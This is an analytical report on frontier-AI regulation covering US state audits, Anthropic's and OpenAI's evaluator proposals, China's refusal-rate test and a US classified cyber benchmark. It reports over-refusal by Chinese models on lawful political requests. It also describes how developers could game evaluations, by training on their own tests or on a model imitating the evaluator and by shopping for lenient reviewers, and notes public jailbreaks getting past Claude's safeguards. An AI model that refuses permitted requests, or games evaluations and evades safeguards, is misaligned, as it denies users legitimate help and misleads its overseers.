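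Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from documenting a process to demonstrating that it works as intended. An auditor could, for instance, compare a company's promise to limit access to model weights with its access logs. If the framework permits 40 employees to copy the weights and the logs show that 400 can, the company has failed to follow its own rule. The audit would be less useful if the framework had promised only "reasonable" access controls.

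The audit's timing also limits its use as a check before release. A developer that launches a model in February may not have its conduct examined until the end of the year. The developer must publish a transparency report at or before launch, but it writes that report itself.

### The federal dispute over state law

One dispute over the FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the pending federal bills, concerns what should happen to the state laws. The Trump administration wants a national framework that overrides state AI laws it considers burdensome, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge such laws in court. A single set of rules would spare developers the cost of complying with several. CSIS argues that the state experiments should continue so that Congress can learn from them, and considers this compatible with an eventual federal law.

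The most potential evidence would be lost in Illinois. If Congress overrides the state's law before 2028 without requiring similar audits, nobody will learn from that law whether independent auditors can find serious failures at frontier developers.

### Grading the developers' frameworks

How much these rules achieve depends heavily on what developers write in their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The researchers scored each company on each criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and published the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement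 for each one.

Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice promised by any company in the group on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
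| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The biggest gap is in assigning responsibility, where companies can copy established practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Analysis has the lowest ceiling, probably because some of the necessary science does not exist yet.

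Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, since their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI mostly described research the companies hoped to do. Many frameworks left companies free to decide later about major steps such as pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why.

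The percentages measure the companies' written commitments, not how safe the companies are, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes. They assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The benchmark came from earlier work by some of the same researchers, so another group of experts might have chosen different criteria or weights. The finding that the frameworks are vague is more reliable than the ranking of the companies, because readers can check the quoted passages.

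### Would published process criteria produce better paperwork?

A company could raise its score a good deal by rewriting its framework. It could name a risk executive who has no authority to stop a release, or discuss unknown risks in a paragraph that its engineers never read. This would be a form of overfitting to the test, but it would happen through lawyers editing documents rather than through model training. The study compared documents and did not observe what staff did, so it can't show whether companies do this.

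Outside researchers give specific promises better grades, but the state laws give developers a reason to be vague. A specific promise is easier to break, and in California a broken promise can lead to a penalty. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Until courts or regulators settle that, a cautious legal department has good reason to prefer "may consider" to "will". An Illinois audit could strengthen this preference, since a developer with a vague framework has less to explain to its auditor.

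Minimum requirements would help make frameworks less vague, and access to records and staff would help auditors detect empty promises. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in *Trust but Verify*, identifies the level of detail required in frameworks as one of the main choices California faces in implementing SB 53. A regulator could, for example, require every developer to state the measured result at which it would delay a release, but let the developer choose the number. Outsiders could then compare the numbers and notice if a developer raised its own after a disappointing evaluation.

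There is also a good argument for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. The Carnegie report argues that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Requiring developers to disclose their practices and evidence gives lawmakers something to base later rules on. The argument is weaker if the disclosures are too vague to compare.

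### What an examination of the finished model cannot reach

The best argument for process criteria is that some dangers arise before there is a finished model to test. A thief who copies the weights from a poorly guarded server during development gets the model without the safeguards that the developer adds for customers. The stolen copy can then help the thief attack a computer network, however well the released version performs in tests. Only security rules, such as those in the EU Code and the state laws, address this danger.

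Internal use presents a similar problem, because a developer may use a new model for programming or research for months before selling it, and give it access to systems that no customer could reach. A test just before release would come too late to prevent an accident during those months. SB 53 covers these risks directly. Under the EU Code, developers also run lighter evaluations at chosen points during training and development, so that they can tighten security before a model reaches its full ability.

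Process inspections can also make test results more informative. An inspector with access to the developer's records could search the training data for the test questions and count how many versions the developer tried before submitting the one that scored best. None of the three American state laws specifically requires these checks. They would suit a compulsory audit, but only if the law or the developer's framework required the developer to keep the relevant records.

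## Anthropic's proposal for independent evaluators and a power to block

Anthropic supported the disclosure laws in California and Illinois, but by June 2026 it no longer thought disclosure was enough. Amodei explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published that month. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could have burdened companies and still missed the real dangers. In his view, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds serious software vulnerabilities on a large scale, had since shown that the risks were real.

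Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regulator patterned on the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Anthropic (2026) published the details with the essay, in the *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework has outsiders regularly review a developer's account of its risks, and lets an agency step in if the review goes badly. This is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, but the framework does not require a favourable finding before each release.

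### Which developers, and which risks

The framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A start-up with little revenue that spent $800 million a year on AI research and development would be exempt, even if it trained a much larger model. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later.

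The obligations focus on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could make any of the other three worse. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers.

### What developers and evaluators would publish

The developer would test its own models for each of the four risks, using methods described in its published safety framework. When it released a materially more capable model to the public, or one with materially weaker safeguards, it would issue a system card reporting the model's capabilities and test results.

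The developer would also publish a risk report on its models as a group at least every six months. The report would cover what the models can do, how they could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic wants readers of the public version to reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone with all the developer's information. The developer could redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it could not leave out a test result that would change that conclusion.

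Developers would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator, with no financial interest in the company, within six months of the law being enacted. The evaluator would receive the developer's latest risk report without redactions, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review assessing the report's information, reasoning and redactions, and stating whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. The evaluator could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer had treated it, as long as it didn't reveal confidential information.

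Suppose a developer reports, based on a written quiz, that its model would give an untrained person little help in making a pathogen. The evaluator could object that a quiz is weak evidence about laboratory work, ask how hard the testers tried, and run its own experiments. Those experiments require models with reduced safeguards. The framework's security rules cover the possibility that evaluators will handle such models, but its list of what evaluators must receive does not mention them.

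### When an agency could act

An agency would read the system cards, risk reports and reviews, and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with safeguards working.

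The agency could fine a developer for releasing models with inadequately controlled risks, or bar it from deploying more covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body with a pass mark. Anthropic's framework has no numerical pass mark and no test that every model must take. The nearest equivalent is the phrase "significant risk", which one competent evaluator might apply to a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and another only to a one-in-a-hundred chance.

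Anthropic also suggests several optional safeguards against misuse of the agency's power. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court for every remedy, or require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a fast appeal. They could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, an option the framework calls "cabined discretion".

That option could matter a great deal. For example, government scientists with classified information about a foreign weapons programme might conclude that a model would be useful to it, while the developer and its evaluator, who have not seen the information, find no significant risk. The agency could not act on its scientists' conclusion and would have to find a procedural fault or persuade the evaluator to look again. Anthropic hopes that a government body will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job. That body's findings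 would presumably count as an independent evaluation, and the restriction would then matter much less.

### Evaluator shopping

Anthropic recognises that developers may seek out the least demanding and most lenient evaluators, which it calls evaluator shopping. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose four of five qualified evaluators would call a borderline model's risk significant and the fifth would not. A developer that has read their earlier reviews can hire the fifth. The other four may then become more lenient to avoid losing clients.

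Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, at least when the stakes are high. In the example, random assignment would cut the developer's chance of getting the lenient evaluator to one in five. Government or a common industry fund could also pay evaluators, so that no single client could threaten their income. Anthropic also suggests post-employment cooling-off periods, which California's legislators dropped from AB 1405.

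Random assignment is the strongest of these remedies because it takes the choice away from the developer. But it needs several competent evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature supply does not exist. Ratings are easier to introduce, though a review can be well argued and still reach the wrong conclusion. Pooled funding would leave evaluators dependent on the industry as a whole unless the government paid. The framework recommends that developers engage an evaluator, but says only that agencies "could" assign one at random. For now, developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic has given staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, what it calls "employee-like access", and is in early talks with other organisations.

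### The draft bill of autumn 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, but its power to block models is considerably narrower than the framework's. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

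*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the harm figures match those in California's AI laws. The word "imminent" makes the larger difference. Under the framework, an agency could block a developer's next release because the developer had failed to publish a risk report. That would not be enough under the draft, which would require the Commerce Department to show that a disaster was close.

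The department would have to show this to a federal court in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the department would need its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. By contrast, under the framework's optional restriction, the agency would rely on the evaluator's findings and could not substitute its own. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

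The draft also omits the framework's main defences against evaluator shopping. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own qualifications, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, while the bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The June framework said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

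Bullock nevertheless called the draft "pretty reasonable". In comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he credits it with keeping auditors in place continuously and giving them better access to information than the rival FRONTIER Act would. He also defends the draft's weak enforcement. He argues that the powers to write rules and order emergency shutdowns are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse, so someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit them. Anthropic has some experience of such treatment, as the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

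A court is a reasonable protection against a vindictive official, and the framework had already proposed fast-tracked cases and temporary orders for emergencies. The imminence requirement is harder to justify as such a protection, because a judge could also reject a politically motivated case under a lower threshold. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On November 5, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft. By contrast, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act published a revised outline on November 19 that would let more protective state laws survive.

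### OpenAI's proposal for tests that cannot block a release

OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release, once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, had the staff and expertise to do it. CAISI would assess the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

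In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this evaluation would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Disclosure and liability for severe harm would still pressure a developer that ignored a warning, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

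OpenAI's proposal therefore provides for an outside examination of the most capable models before public release, which Anthropic's framework does not, although a missed deadline would allow a model to be released without one. An FAA for AI would need both this examination and the sanctions that Anthropic's framework includes and OpenAI's proposal lacks.

Khan also questions the need for private evaluators. Governments usually use accredited private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might start sooner and would not depend on the companies for fees. But they would have to compete with those companies for scarce experts.

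### Training a model to satisfy a judge

No law yet makes a model's release depend on this kind of judgement, so its effect on training can only be inferred. The design has a clear advantage over a published test because developers would have no official list of questions to train on and no score at which they could stop. An evaluator who suspected that a model had learned a particular test could use another, or ask the developer how the model was trained.

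But the evaluator would start from tests the developer had chosen and run. A developer could keep fine-tuning the model until those tests gave reassuring results, then report the results accurately. The evaluator would miss this unless it asked about the training or ran new tests.

Developers would also learn from the published reviews what evaluators find convincing. If evaluators reviewed five developers twice a year, they would produce ten reviews a year, each explaining which evidence they accepted and which they doubted. A developer could have a second model imitate a particular evaluator and use that model's scores as a reward in training. If the evaluator tended to trust models that explain their refusals carefully, training would produce more careful explanations, whether or not the model became harder to misuse.

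Because the evaluator judges the risk that remains after safeguards, the framework also gives developers reason to add safeguards and keep the underlying capability. A company could leave a model's knowledge of virology intact for paying researchers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and install a filter to catch any it fails to refuse. That could be a sensible compromise, but a favourable review could become outdated as soon as someone published a reliable way past the filter.

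Changing evaluators may be easier than changing the model. A developer that picks the most lenient of five reviewers gains in much the same way as one that submits the best-scoring of ten model versions, but it does not have to train anything. Under this design, the rules for choosing evaluators help keep developers from gaming the results, much as secrecy does for a held-out test.

### Large companies and private models

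David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*. On this view, an established company asks for rules that it can afford and its challengers cannot. The thresholds answer this concern well for small companies, which would be exempt, but less well for a company about to become large. Khan calls similar requirements in OpenAI's proposal a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. If evaluation cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 percent of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.01 percent from one earning $50 billion. Public funding for evaluators would reduce the smaller company's disadvantage.

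The framework is also unclear about models that a developer uses only internally. Its risk reports would have to include internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, so an evaluator would at least read about them. But a developer would have to provide a system card only for a model it released for general access, and the agency's power applies to models "as deployed". The framework refers elsewhere to "internal deployment", which suggests that the power could cover models used inside the company, but it never states this. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, considers the October draft weaker on internal use than some existing state laws. OpenAI's proposal is more explicit that assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine highly capable internal deployments, although they could not stop them.

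## China's published test for generative AI services

China has published numerical thresholds, whereas Anthropic's framework leaves "significant risk" to an evaluator's judgement and the EU lets developers choose their own thresholds. Under Chinese standards, before a company opens a chatbot to the public, it should show that at least 90 percent of the model's answers to test questions are acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The company writes the questions itself.

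### Filing before launch

The legal basis for the test is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu describe the measures in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that, for example, incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Article 17 covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before launch. By the CAC's count, 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

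The Measures set no scores. The standards committee TC260 supplied them in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes the document as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. Under these requirements, a provider could assess itself or hire an outside agency, and it submitted the report when it filed. If it assessed itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the assessment.

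The report gave a separate result for each provision. A provider that missed a requirement could still reach an overall conclusion of "partially met", but it had to explain the failure and either show that another measure worked equally well or describe how it planned to comply later. TC260-003 does not state whether the CAC would accept such a filing, so the pass marks may be less rigid than they look.

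The regulator has also audited models itself, in addition to using these reports. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment's finding that specialised CAC teams audited Chinese models, concentrating on how often they responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions. If those teams use their own questions, a developer faces a held-out test as well as the one it wrote.

### Thirty-one risks and three question banks

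In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect that November. SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subversion or separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, and false and harmful information
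- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender or age
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy
- two risks, seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content, for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 safety risks. The provider builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each.

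| Check | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

For the first check, people mark one sample of answers and software marks another, and the model must score at least 90 percent on both. The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 on each of the others. The bank of questions the model should refuse needs at least 20 on each of those 17 risks. Providers should update the first two banks at least once a month.

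### Why refusing everything fails

A chatbot that refused every question would pass the first two checks, because a polite refusal contains hardly any of the listed content, but it would fail the third. One that answered every question would fail the second. Refusing at random would not work either, because the second check requires a refusal rate above 95 percent and the third requires one below 5 percent. With the smallest samples, a service can wrongly answer 15 questions and wrongly refuse another 15 and still pass both.

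The service therefore has to tell apart two sets of questions that overlap in subject. The bank of questions to answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. For example, one user might ask how the National People's Congress elects the president, and another might ask for a leaflet calling for its overthrow. A filter that blocks every mention of the Congress would correctly stop the second request but would also stop the first, so the service has to respond to what the user wants.

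How demanding this is depends on the developer, because the standard fixes the number of questions and their subjects but not their difficulty. A developer could fill one bank with crude calls for rebellion and the other with questions from a school textbook, and even a simple classifier would separate them. A perfect score would then be little evidence of how the model handles the ambiguous requests in between, and any sample of 300 also involves some luck.

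All three are required-behaviour tests. None measures whether a model could break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. TC260-003 did tell providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the warning.

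### From technical document to national standard

The bank sizes and pass marks are the same in both documents, but their status differs. TC260-003 required the pass marks and recommended the bank sizes. The national standard keeps the 90 percent mark in its main text and puts the two refusal marks and the bank sizes in an appendix of reference methods. Its main text still requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others.

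The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, though according to its introduction it supports the filing process. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The organisations that drafted the standard include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

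The standard is stricter than its predecessor in some ways. The question banks must now cover every language the service supports and every medium, such as images and audio. Each group of checks is rated compliant or non-compliant, with no "partially met" rating. Developers must also look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and follow new rules for models that run on users' devices.

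The 2025 standard also drops other provisions of TC260-003, including the rules on who signs the assessment report and three requirements for companies. TC260-003 required companies that build on another firm's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. It also barred them from training on information blocked under Chinese law and required them to assess the security of their chip supply.

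### Rules for the training data

Several requirements apply before the model is trained. A provider must sample each data source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", which mainly means it contains one of the first 29 risks, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider checks again after collection and then filters everything it intends to use.

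An assessor following the reference methods checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must pass. Software examines a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass. Providers that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. The standard also sets rules for the examples that people label for fine-tuning. If a spot check finds illegal content in a batch meant to teach the model a task, the provider must discard the whole batch.

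The standard suggests training on questions like those in the test. A developer can, for example, collect questions that make its model produce risky output, use them to improve the model, and then test it again. The assessor looks for evidence of such safety training in the developer's records. The standard does not require the developer to keep the training questions separate from those in the final assessment, so a developer could train on its own test, pass it, and still comply with every provision.

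The wording also favours changing the model over adding a filter. The 90 percent mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as what the model produces directly, before any other processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards would not improve the score. But the standard refers to the model's refusal rate without defining a refusal, so a provider might count requests that a filter blocks as refusals.

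### Refusals by Chinese and foreign models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

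DeepSeek was also less accurate. About 22 percent of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. The bank of questions that models should answer is supposed to catch mistaken refusals like this one.

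The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse would not explain the pattern. Asking in English instead of Chinese changed each model's refusal rate, but by much less than the difference between the two groups of models, which means that Chinese-language data cannot account for the whole gap.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, controlled the questions more tightly. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, offered a plan for organising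 a petition in a Canadian city but not in a Chinese one.

Four American models also refused 22.9 percent of the time when the setting was China, compared with almost zero elsewhere. These models do not go through the Chinese filing process to serve American users, so the Chinese test probably did not cause their behaviour. But the effect was far larger in the Chinese models.

The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise other people and 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise support for the government, but also 42 percent of requests to express criticism without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four recognised such criticism as non-mobilising about 95 percent of the time. The models could make the distinction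 but often did not act on it. To pass a test of two question sets, a model must act on a distinction, wherever the developer has drawn it.

In Chinese, 23 percent of the models' answers to political questions were deflections, such as referrals to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would have missed these deflections.

### In the weights or in a filter

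DeepSeek uses both. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 646 sensitive topics through the company's own programming interface, and some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter around the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

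Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it without the company's filters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the model still censored its answers when run this way. They put 30 questions to R1 on each of 96 topics derived from material censored on the Chinese internet, and it gave only censored responses on 66 of those topics. Most censored responses in their larger collection of about 10,000 were stock statements favourable to China, and fewer than 3 percent were outright refusals.

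The same researchers measured how much training this behaviour takes. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned a small open model on the mixture. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. It also began to censor other political topics. If this holds for larger models, a developer can raise a model's refusal rate with little training but will have more trouble limiting refusals to the intended topics, which is the problem the 5 percent limit addresses.

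Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested nine open-weight models, eight of them Chinese, and also found the behaviour in the weights. When Frank suppressed an internal signal associated with politically sensitive subjects in four of the models, three gave accurate answers, so training had not removed the facts from them. The fourth often substituted the wrong historical events.

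In one model family, refusals fell from 25 percent to zero over three generations, while Frank's measure of steering towards official accounts rose to its maximum. His prompt sets were small and another AI model scored the steering, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the result fits the standard's incentives, because a model that answers a sensitive question with the official position avoids both a wrongful refusal and most of the listed political risks. Commercial competition could produce the same change, since customers dislike refusals too.

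### The test and the content law behind it

None of these studies isolates the effect of the test. Every Chinese service that must take it is also subject to Article 4, and would have reason to avoid banned content even without a pass mark. Article 4 is stricter in one respect, because it bans the content outright, whereas a model can pass the test with such content in up to a tenth of its sampled answers.

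TC260's finished test cannot explain BaiChuan's 60 percent refusal rate, because Pan and Xu questioned BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot in 2023, before TC260 published the final version. A preliminary draft appeared in October of that year. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This suggests the law may have influenced refusal rates, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, and Pan and Xu say their study does not establish cause.

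Training data is another possible explanation. Decades of censorship have replaced discussion of some subjects on the Chinese internet with official accounts. Fortune (2026) reports on research into how Chinese propaganda enters an open training dataset, and says that it may affect models built outside China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it evaluated. Companies also make different choices under the same law. Naseh and colleagues collected prompts to which R1 had given censored answers. DeepSeek's V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, gave censored answers to only 13 percent of them. Part of the difference arises because the set included only prompts that R1 had censored.

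There is more direct evidence that the regulator can change how companies build their systems. During a 2025 enforcement campaign, the CAC reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages, and that other companies had improved their filters for political and pornographic content. The CAC was reporting on its own success, and its report concerns the content rules in general rather than the scores.

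The limit on wrongful refusals offers the best chance of separating the test's effects from the law's. A ban on content gives a company reason to refuse more, but the test also penalises it for refusing too much. Researchers could compare versions of the same company's model from before and after February 2024, using questions it should refuse and questions it should answer. They would also need to test foreign models from the same period, because developers everywhere have been trying to reduce needless refusals.

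## The United States' classified benchmark and the bill for mandatory NSA review

The US government keeps both its benchmark and its pass mark classified, whereas China publishes its pass marks and lets companies write the questions. The US does not require any developer to take part, but a bill introduced in the House in November 2026 would make a government review compulsory.

### The order of June 2, 2026

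*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a framework for using it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to covered models, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive them early.

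Under the order, government access lasts up to 30 days, counted back from the day the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The benchmark is a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model that crosses its threshold becomes eligible for closer examination, but the order does not specify any finding that should delay the model's release. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with extensive knowledge of dangerous biological viruses but poor hacking ability would fall outside it.

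Earlier plans went further. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days of access, and an earlier draft would have been mandatory. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had talked about requiring developers to prove their systems safe, as drug companies must.

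Developers had been letting the government test their models since 2024, when CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was called the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Anthropic had released the model in October and kept it on sale.

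Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop notes in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too small for systematic testing. The June order does not name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

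The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause only restricts what officials can claim that section allows. Another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and companies cannot enforce the order in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used one of those powers against Anthropic.

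### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's employees. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

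Anthropic did not name the legal instrument more precisely. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter in which the Commerce Department required export licences for the models. Such a letter lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without first writing a general rule. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho), a briefing for Congress, also attributes the controls to the Commerce Department.

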